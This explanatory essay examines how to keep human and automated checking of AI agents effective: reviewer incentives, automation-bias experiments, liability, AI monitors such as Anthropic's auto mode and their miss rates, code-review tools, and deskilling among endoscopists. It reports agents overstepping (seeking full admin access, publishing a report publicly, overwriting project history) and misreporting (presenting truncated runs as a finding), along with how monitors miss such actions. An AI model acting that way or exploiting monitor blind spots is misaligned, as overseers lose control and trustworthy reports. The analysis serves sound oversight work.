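A year later, Deloitte had to correct another report, on merging three universities in Western Australia. The state had paid A$166,000 for it, and Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. Some of its references did not exist either (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). An appendix gave the total of two costs as A$399 million, when they add up to A$659 million. Nobody has established that AI caused this error, which a reviewer could have found by adding the two costs. Outsiders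 again found the errors, starting with a post on Reddit.

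## Why paying people to check gets harder as AI improves

A reviewer who can find errors still needs a reason to look for them. Suppose the accounts department pays its reviewers $1 for every invoice that turns out right, and the agent gets 2% of the 1,000 daily invoices wrong. Reviewers who approve everything unread earn $980. If they spend 67 hours checking and catch 80% of the errors, they earn $996, so checking earns them about 24 cents extra per hour. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.5%, checking earns them only about 6 cents extra per hour.

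Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 as the human-AI contracting paradox. A reviewer who does nothing is right whenever the AI is right, so pay for accuracy mostly rewards the AI's work. The more reliable the AI, the more a company has to pay to keep people vigilant, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. A rational company may therefore decide against combining a person with an AI, even if the two together would give the best results. The company can pay more for vigilance, limit or delay its use of AI, stop checking the AI's work and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

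Some evidence supports choosing a worse AI when people check its work. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes theoretical work in which Susan Athey and her co-authors similarly find that a firm may want to leave a decision to a person even if the AI would decide better, because having the authority motivates people to pay attention.

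But a worse AI is only worth using if it makes reviewers much more attentive. If an agent gets 10% of cases wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, 5% of the results are still wrong. The reviewer would have to catch 90% of the errors to match an agent with a 1% error rate and no reviewer. A more practical suggestion in the Wharton summary is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

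### What half an effort costs

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), the question is whether a cleverer payment rule could solve the problem. The AI gives a wrong output with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e, from 0 (submitting the AI's output unread) to 1, and catches and corrects an error with probability q(e). The company can't observe the effort. It sees only whether the final output is right, which happens with probability

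accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

In the simplest case, q(e) = e and effort costs the reviewer e²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If the company pays a reward R for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain is R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2. Extra effort raises the expected reward at the rate Rp and the cost at the rate e, so the reviewer stops at e = Rp. Getting the reviewer to half effort (e = 0.5) therefore requires R = 5 when the AI errs 10% of the time, and R = 50 when it errs 1% of the time.

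| AI error rate | Reward per correct output for half effort | Expected pay per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 |

Half effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 in the same units. Nearly all of the pay is for outputs the AI got right by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same free-riding in investment work, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay more.

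Yin and colleagues prove two general versions. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, and reviewers care only about their average earnings, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort is at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C depends on the effort. Halving the error rate doubles this minimum. Random spot checks don't lower it, because checking one output in ten for ten times the reward gives the reviewer the same incentive.

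The other theorem covers any scheme based only on accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target and comparisons with other reviewers. For the same kind of reviewer, the required pay grows at least as fast as C × log(1/p). This is a much weaker result, because each tenfold improvement in the AI adds a fixed amount to the minimum instead of multiplying it by ten, but the minimum still grows without limit.

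Both theorems assume that pay can't be negative. If the company could fine a reviewer 50 for each wrong output they missed, the reviewer would put in half of full effort at a 1% error rate. A fee of 0.375 per case would cover the average fine (0.25) and the effort (0.125). But the fines would be hard to collect, since hardly any employee could repay a $1 million transfer to a fraudster.

The proof of the broader theorem also requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. A company could instead judge longer batches of work as its AI improves. In the simple case with 1% errors, a bonus of about 82 for each batch of 100 outputs without a mistake also produces half effort, at an expected cost of only 0.50 per case. The paradox is therefore less absolute than "any scheme" suggests. But someone has to check all 100 outputs a second time, and reviewers who make the intended effort still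 lose the bonus about 39% of the time.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose to pay for catching planted test cases, which they call sentinel tasks. The company makes the AI's output wrong on purpose in a random share of cases, ρ, and pays a bonus b whenever the reviewer corrects one. In the simple case the reviewer's effort is now ρ × b. With 5% of cases planted and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however accurate the AI is. The reviewer catches half of the plants, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per case, compared with 49.75 for the same effort under accuracy pay at a 1% error rate. (The company also has the expense of making the plants, and of any base pay.)

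In economics, Rahman (2012) showed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* that a contract can motivate monitors to do their job even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see whether they do it or what they observe.

Planted cases work only if the company knows the right answers, the errors are realistic, and reviewers can't spot them without doing the check. The company can easily alter many correct outputs, but the results may not look like mistakes the AI would make. It can also reuse real AI errors that somebody has already corrected. These look natural but are limited in number, and they include only the kinds of error that people have managed to catch. A reviewer trained on them may never learn to look for other kinds.

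If reviewers can recognise some of the plants, they have less incentive to check the other cases, but they still have some. If they believe that an ordinary-looking case has a 4% chance of being a plant instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can pick out every plant at a glance, they make no effort on the rest. Recognising a plant only after checking the case does no harm, because they have already done the work.

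The model also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer in the accounts department could collect every bonus by rejecting every invoice, so the company would also have to penalize wrongful rejections. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated workers programmed to respond to bonuses. In one test these workers made only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives, but real reviewers may react in ways the simulation didn't include.

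Even a perfect scheme would not make checking worthwhile for every task. At a 1% error rate, a checker working at half effort prevents one error in 200 cases, so the bonuses come to 50 per error prevented. At a 0.1% error rate, they come to 500. Planted cases keep the cost of attention steady, but the cost per real error caught still rises as the AI improves.

### When the worker chooses whether to check

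Many employees decide for themselves whether to give a task to AI and how closely to check the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models both choices. In the model, a worker who finds an error in the AI's output redoes the task by hand. Workers weigh their own gains and losses, which differ from the company's.

In the paper's main illustration, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI at 65%. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the company. The table uses these values for a worker for whom the effort of a manual task is equivalent to a loss of 2.5.

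| What the worker does | Tasks that succeed | Worker's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks well | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is good at finding errors will delegate and check, which benefits both the worker and the company. For a worker who is bad at it, checking isn't worth the effort, so they delegate everything unchecked and the company does worse than before it introduced AI. This happens without laziness or automation bias, because the worker is correctly choosing the better of the available options.

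The switch can also be sudden, so a slightly better AI can make the results much worse. Suppose a faster worker, for whom a manual task costs 1.35, is too poor at checking to bother with it. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, working by hand is worth 3.15 to this person and delegating is worth 3.10, so the work stays manual. If the AI's success rate rises to 66%, delegating is worth 3.24. The worker then delegates everything, and the share of tasks that succeed drops from 75% to 66%.

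This particular loss disappears once the AI is as accurate as the worker. The danger is greatest for tasks that AI does well enough to tempt people to rely on it, but still worse than a person would. Huang and colleagues derive these patterns from assumptions about costs and rewards, so how often they occur in real workplaces still has to be measured.

### What bonuses do in experiments

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a similar calculation. A rational person accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right is higher by more than

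cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a person earns 6 pence for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. If thinking about a case costs them the equivalent of 0.6 pence, it is worth doing only if they are at least 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the AI.

They then paid 180 people to identify distorted images within five minutes. On each image, participants could accept the AI's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence for any correct answer, plus a bonus if they had worked it out themselves. For one of these groups, the bonus was 3 pence on every image. For the other, it was 6 pence, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

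| Payment | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Correct answers | Correct where people tend to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus where the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonuses changed behaviour far more than they changed accuracy. With a bonus on every image, people often chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway (45%, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus). Some of those matches must be honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they did it for the money. The targeted bonus helped on the images where people had something to add, but it also increased mental strain and slightly reduced the number of images completed.

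Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and an AI assistant secretly set up to give that answer on some of them. Participants who consulted it followed the wrong advice about 80% of the time. In a later experiment with 450 people, immediate feedback and a 20-cent bonus for right answers raised the share of faulty advice that participants rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The same participants received both, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and reviewers at work seldom learn that quickly whether an approval was a mistake.

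Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people questions about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI almost always got them wrong. Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and could decline to answer without losing money. In three experiments, the stakes raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice from 7–11% to 14–17%. People without AI got around 30% right.

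Rare errors can't explain that result, because the AI was nearly always wrong and participants would have done better to ignore it. A bonus can only motivate people to use evidence they have, and these participants didn't know how bad the advice was and had no easy way to check it.

All of these were short online or laboratory tasks with small sums at stake. They are better evidence that a badly aimed bonus can fail than that a well-designed one would fail in an accounts department.

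### Who pays for a miss

Liability is another way to give people a reason to check. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a user, such as a doctor or a bank, who buys an AI's predictions and makes the final decision. If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, they should be fully liable for harm to others. They then take proper care and pay less for an inaccurate AI, which gives its maker a reason to improve it. If users overestimate the AI, they take too little care and the maker can profit from their mistake, so it may be better to make the maker liable for part of the harm.

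De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, add that making the AI's operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. An employee's personal liability fails this condition as AI improves because, like accuracy pay, it gives less reason to check when errors are rarer. In the simple case above, a reviewer who would lose 50 for each wrong output makes half of full effort when the AI errs 1% of the time, but only a twentieth when it errs 0.1% of the time.

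The law on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions is unsettled. The EU extended its Product Liability Directive to software in 2024, but the European Commission formally withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in October 2025. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a person who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds for eight hours. Under European data protection law, the company behind the agent stays accountable for what the agent does with personal data, whether or not the reviewer approved it. But according to the book, no court has yet divided responsibility between the company and the reviewer.

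People can be blamed for an automated system's failure without a court ruling. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when a complex automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She called this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator protects the system by taking the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds this pattern in accounts of the Chernobyl disaster, the loss of Air France flight 447 and a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. In its AI example, a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, and people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake.

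This gives companies an option beyond those of Bastani and Cachon: keeping the check in name only. A reviewer who catches almost nothing still lets a company tell customers or regulators that a person approved every action. The company avoids paying for real vigilance, and the reviewer takes the blame for a miss that the workload made likely.

### Reviewers who care about the work

Nurses, accountants and engineers have reasons to check things besides being paid for each error they find. They have professional standards and reputations, and many would be ashamed to sign something they hadn't read. The models above leave most of this out and describe what economists call a rational cheater, who shirks whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss.

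In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested that description with a field experiment that varied how often an employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of the employees shirked more when monitoring fell, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't respond at all. So the theorems of Yin and colleagues probably apply to only some reviewers, and a company can't easily tell in advance which ones.

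Some motives weaken as errors become rare, just as accuracy pay does. In the simple case, if catching an error is as satisfying to a reviewer as earning 5, that satisfaction produces half of full effort when the AI errs 10% of the time, but only a twentieth when it errs 1% of the time. A rule such as "I read everything I sign" should last longer because it doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. A heavier workload can still break it, since nobody can keep to it with three times as many invoices and the same hours.

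Reputation has a similar weakness, because it depends on colleagues being able to see who is good at checking. Suppose two reviewers each handle 2,000 invoices a month, and one catches 80% of the errors while the other catches 20%. At a 2% error rate, they catch 32 and 8 errors a month, a difference any manager would notice. At 0.1%, they catch an average of 1.6 and 0.4, a difference a manager could easily put down to luck. One disastrous miss can still ruin a reviewer's career, but only after the loss has occurred.

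The Wharton summary asserts that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Dell'Acqua's experiment partly supports this, because the participants were professionals and the more experienced recruiters drove the result. Employers may also influence how well these norms hold up. In Nagin and colleagues' experiment, whether employees responded to reduced monitoring was related to how well they felt their employer treated them in general. A company that uses its reviewers mainly to absorb blame may therefore lose the goodwill that made some of them check carefully without a bonus.

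## Using AI to check AI

An automated checker doesn't tire or need to be motivated. Usually, a second AI model examines each action an agent proposes, or each result it delivers, and passes it, blocks it or refers it to a person. *GPT-6 Astra* lists such a check, called auto-review, among the protections that users of OpenAI's work agents normally get. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

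### Passing, blocking and referring

Auto mode spends little effort checking safe actions. In the version that Anthropic describes in detail, the agent can read and search files without a check, and can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect the changes later. For most other actions, a model quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it reconsiders the action, reasoning at length before making a final decision.

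| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer plus second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The quick answer alone would interrupt the agent about once in every 12 harmless actions, compared with once in 250 for the full check. In exchange, the second look releases some dangerous actions that the first had stopped. (The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true figure for the full check could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.)

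A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person. The check stopped the same share of planted commands no matter how long a session had lasted.

Its main weakness is missing context. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier steps. Anthropic removed the explanations so that persuasive ones couldn't sway the decision, and the check did worse in tests when it had the full record. But if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by number, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked that number up or made it up. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the check missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things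 the user had plainly asked for.

### A filter or a second reader

An accounts department could use a checker in two ways. Suppose that 20 of the day's 1,000 invoices are wrong, and that the checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones. It then flags 16 + 49 = 65 invoices. People could read only those, which takes about 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of 67 hours. Or they could keep reading everything, and the company would hold back any invoice that either they or the checker rejects. In the table, people also catch 80% of the errors they see.

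| Arrangement | Invoices people read | Wrong invoices paid |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 | 4 |
| People read what the checker flags | 65 | 7.2 |
| Either can reject, and their misses are unrelated | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Either can reject, and they miss the same invoices | 1,000 | 4 |

Filtering saves nearly all of the reviewing time but lets more errors through. People never see the four wrong invoices that the checker passed, so those get through however careful the reviewers are. They also release some of the sixteen wrong ones that it flagged, though probably fewer than the table assumes, because errors are no longer rare. One flagged invoice in four is wrong, compared with one in fifty before filtering.

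### When two checks miss the same errors

Reading everything twice is expensive, and its value depends on how far the two checks' misses overlap:

share of errors escaping = share the first check misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two checks each catch 80% of errors and miss errors independently of each other, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, together they miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. If the second check catches half of the errors the first missed, together they miss 10%.

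The same arithmetic applies to running a checker several times on the same work, which the reviewers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated highly. If each pass missed 20% of errors independently, five passes would miss only 0.03%. But five passes by one model, with the same instructions and documents, will miss many of the same errors, and the company could believe that almost no errors get through when close to 20% do.

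Two checks can make the same error because they rely on the same information. Every checker that relies on the outdated purchasing procedure will approve the consulting firm's $45,000 invoice. A second checker from another AI company would make the same mistake unless it were given the current policy.

An AI checker can also share errors with the model it checks because the two are similar. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgments, and those of other models in the same family, even after the researchers controlled for quality. This may be because the same stylistic preferences shape both how a model writes and how it grades. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

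This already matters in hiring, where applicants use AI to polish their résumés and employers use AI to screen them. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an experiment in which models consistently preferred résumés they had written, even when the content was equally good. The measured bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88%. These studies measure preference rather than how many factual errors two similar models would both miss, but they are a good reason not to assume that the misses are unrelated.

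A person who has been working with the agent may not check its work independently either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. On four choices of method, the agent argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by a coin flip without the participants' knowledge. They went with the agent's option 86% of the time. Asked to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The experiment doesn't measure missed mistakes, since both options were defensible, but most of these specialists would probably have gone along with the agent if it had been wrong.

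### What people added to the automated check

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands makes it possible to calculate an actual overlap. Anthropic published the totals for each side, and the number that only one side stopped. The other entries follow by subtraction:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
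| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode had missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Adding the human check raised the combined catch from 89.0% to 89.6%. (These percentages for the overlap and the combined catch are calculations from Anthropic's counts, not results that Anthropic reports.)

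Some of the commands were evidently hard for both. But the overlap explains little of the disappointing total, because the combined catch would have been only 90.5% even if their misses had been unrelated. The testers added little mainly because they caught so few commands overall. The overlap is also less certain than it looks from the counts, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If the 116 misses were mostly repeats of two or three commands, the 5% describes those commands and not dangerous commands in general.

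A skilled reviewer could add much more. A reviewer who refused 80% of all dangerous commands, and whose misses were unrelated to auto mode's, would stop about 93 of the 116 and raise the combined catch rate to nearly 98%. If the reviewer's misses overlapped with auto mode's as strongly as the testers' did, the combined rate would be about 92%. We can't tell which estimate is closer from an experiment on testers who had no stake in the code.

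There is some reason to expect the higher figure when the reviewer also requested the work. Anthropic examined the real dangerous actions that its check had let through and found that, in most of them, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the prompt can catch these errors because they know what their request meant, while a hired reviewer in another department would have to ask.

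### How AI code reviewers perform

Checking finished work is harder than stopping a dangerous command, and most of the data on it come from software. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests by coding agents in public projects. The table covers the 2,456 pull requests that had comments but no formal approval or rejection.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Abandoned | Still open |
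|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewers only | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Mostly automated reviewers | 117 | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Both equally | 604 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers should supplement human review rather than replace it. The merge rates alone support little of that conclusion.

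A change that nobody wants will get no human comments and won't be merged, however good the automated review is. The middle rows fit this explanation, because the merge rate is above 60% wherever at least one person took part, even when automated reviewers wrote most of the comments. A reviewer that correctly finds a fatal flaw also lowers the merge rate.

Their second measure is the share of comments that are signal rather than noise. They counted a comment as signal if it raised a serious matter, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. In 59 of the 98 abandoned pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, less than 30% of the comments were signal. GitHub's Copilot averaged about 20%, so a developer would read about five of its comments to find one that matters. Twelve of the thirteen tools averaged below 60%, and the other had reviewed only one pull request.

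The measure relies partly on keywords, so it can miss a useful comment that uses none of them. Chowdhury and colleagues also didn't apply it to merged pull requests or to human comments, so it can't show that noise caused the abandonment. Many human comments concern naming and style, and the measure would count those as noise too. The paper cites a large analysis that gives better evidence that developers find automated comments less useful. Developers acted on 60% of human comments but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from automated reviewers. Some of that gap may be due to politeness, since it is harder to ignore a colleague than a tool.

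Companies that sell these tools report much better results. Qodo, one such company, surveyed 609 developers, and 81% of those who used AI review said quality had improved. It also found that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was switched on, but people may not have read all of those pull requests.

Newer evidence is more favourable but less direct. In the summer 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, most respondents said AI had made their reviews better. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts did not rise as AI took over much of the reviewing. Neither study measured what share of errors the AI reviewers caught.

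### Judging work that has no answer key

Much office work has no equivalent of a crash or a failed test, so the checker has to judge whether the work is good. The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that call for judgement.

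To catch some errors, a checker has to question how an experiment was set up, as well as compare the findings with the data. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that only compared this finding with the data would approve it, because the runs did fail.

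*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), a follow-up, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement more directly. They asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then made 92 pairs of proposals from the most confident and clear-cut judgements, and asked models which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin flip. The margin of error was about 10 points, so even the best model may have been guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of agents, scored near 50%.

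Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how closely each one answered it and too little to whether each was a good idea.

The answer key is the researchers' opinion, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. Those opinions weren't very stable either. Even for judgements the researchers felt strongly about, their agreement was only 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards. A commenter discussing *TASTE* online objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time.

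*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar split in political science, where the latest models design better studies than a prominent political scientist's published ones but seldom come up with better research questions. A model may therefore check a study's methods well but judge poorly whether the study was worth doing.

### The dispute over AI-led verification

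Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion. They argue that human checking stays expensive while AI checking gets cheaper as computing power grows, so companies can afford to verify more tasks. Recommending a supplier for a ten-year contract then appears to move from the runaway risk zone to the safe industrial zone. But if the checker has the same blind spots as the agent, bad recommendations still go through, and the company records everything as verified. This leaves the company worse off than if it had known the work was unchecked, because it now has no reason to be careful.

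How serious this is depends on how strongly the errors overlap. Catalini and colleagues assume a strong overlap in this part of their model and don't measure it.

Anthropic takes the opposite position on routine actions. It argues that an automated check, which it calls auto mode, should replace approval prompts by default because the check matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. In one example from Anthropic's own offices, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode blocked both actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

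The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic compares its check with people who click through prompts, while Catalini and colleagues compare AI checking with verification that works. A check can be far better than the typical user and still miss the same errors the agent does. Anthropic's experiment can't rule this out, because the agent didn't choose the planted commands. The 52 real cases are a better test. The check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands, though with so few real cases the difference may be chance.

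False confidence could still cancel the gain. The testers missed 910 planted commands, nearly eight times as many as the 116 that auto mode missed. If users trust auto mode so much that they let their agents attempt eight times as many dangerous actions, about as many will get through as before.

Replacing people is easiest to justify when the action and the request are enough to reveal the danger, as with the administrative role, and when a mistake is easy to undo. In the accounts department, this covers duplicate invoices, totals that don't add up and bank details that differ from the supplier's record. For most of these, an ordinary program that compares the numbers is better than a second AI model, because it doesn't misread documents the way the agent does.

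Catalini and colleagues' warning applies most to work where neither the agent nor the checker has the information needed for the check, or where nobody learns for years whether the decision was right. A second model can confirm that a recommended supplier offered the lowest price. But two similar models may agree, for the same bad reasons, about whether that supplier will still be reliable in the eighth year of the contract, and the company won't have the outcomes it needs to find out how often the models are wrong.

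## How experienced workers lose the skill to check

An AI checker that refers doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person can still judge them. A clerk who has matched invoices to orders for fifteen years can do that when the agent is first introduced, but may be worse at it after three years of signing the agent's work and doing little of their own. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. It can weaken both the ability to spot a wrong result and fallback skill, the ability to do the task unaided when the AI fails. In 1983, Bainbridge expected this to happen to plant operators. Researchers have only recently begun to measure it in people who use AI, and their results conflict.

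### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known measurement of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed, so the rate is a fair way to compare performance in two periods only if the patients are alike.

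Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. During a trial, the tool was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

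Before the tool arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The margin of error around this 6-point fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

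However, the order of the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The study has no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were.

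The secondary results are also weak. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't fall at all. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, think this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The adenoma study also carries a correction, according to Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*.

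Two more figures in the paper make other explanations, such as workload, more credible. The detection rate of the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the fourteen men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. At their earlier rates, the women would have found adenomas in about 26 more examinations and the men in about 14 more, so five doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. People who start with an unusually high rate tend to fall back towards the average whatever happens. The rate with the AI switched on was also lower in the later period, at 25.3%, than the 28.4% from before the tool arrived, although after adjustment that difference could be chance. A heavier workload would lower the rates both with and without AI, even if nobody had lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues read the same numbers differently, suggesting that trials of such tools may exaggerate the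 benefit because the doctors working without AI in those trials have already become worse.

### Lost skill or lost effort

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it was off. That would be a change in effort rather than skill, and it would be easier to reverse, because doctors could start looking carefully again without the retraining they would need if they no longer recognised a flat adenoma.

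*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't tell these apart, and proposes a study that could. An employer would introduce the AI to its teams in random order, keep the tasks comparable, and test everyone's unaided error detection throughout. A second randomised group would get extra training to replace the lost practice. If their scores held up while the others' fell, lost practice would be the likely cause.

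### After the tool was taken away

The main follow-up so far comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

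| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, three did worse after the removal than at the start and three did better. The less experienced group seems to have kept some of its gain, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The gain nearly disappears when the analysis accounts for differences between the doctors. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither a loss nor a gain in skill.

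The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a similar decline among experienced doctors. Its margin of error for them allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool also didn't help them while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days but still used AI on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore fade once the tool is gone, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill.

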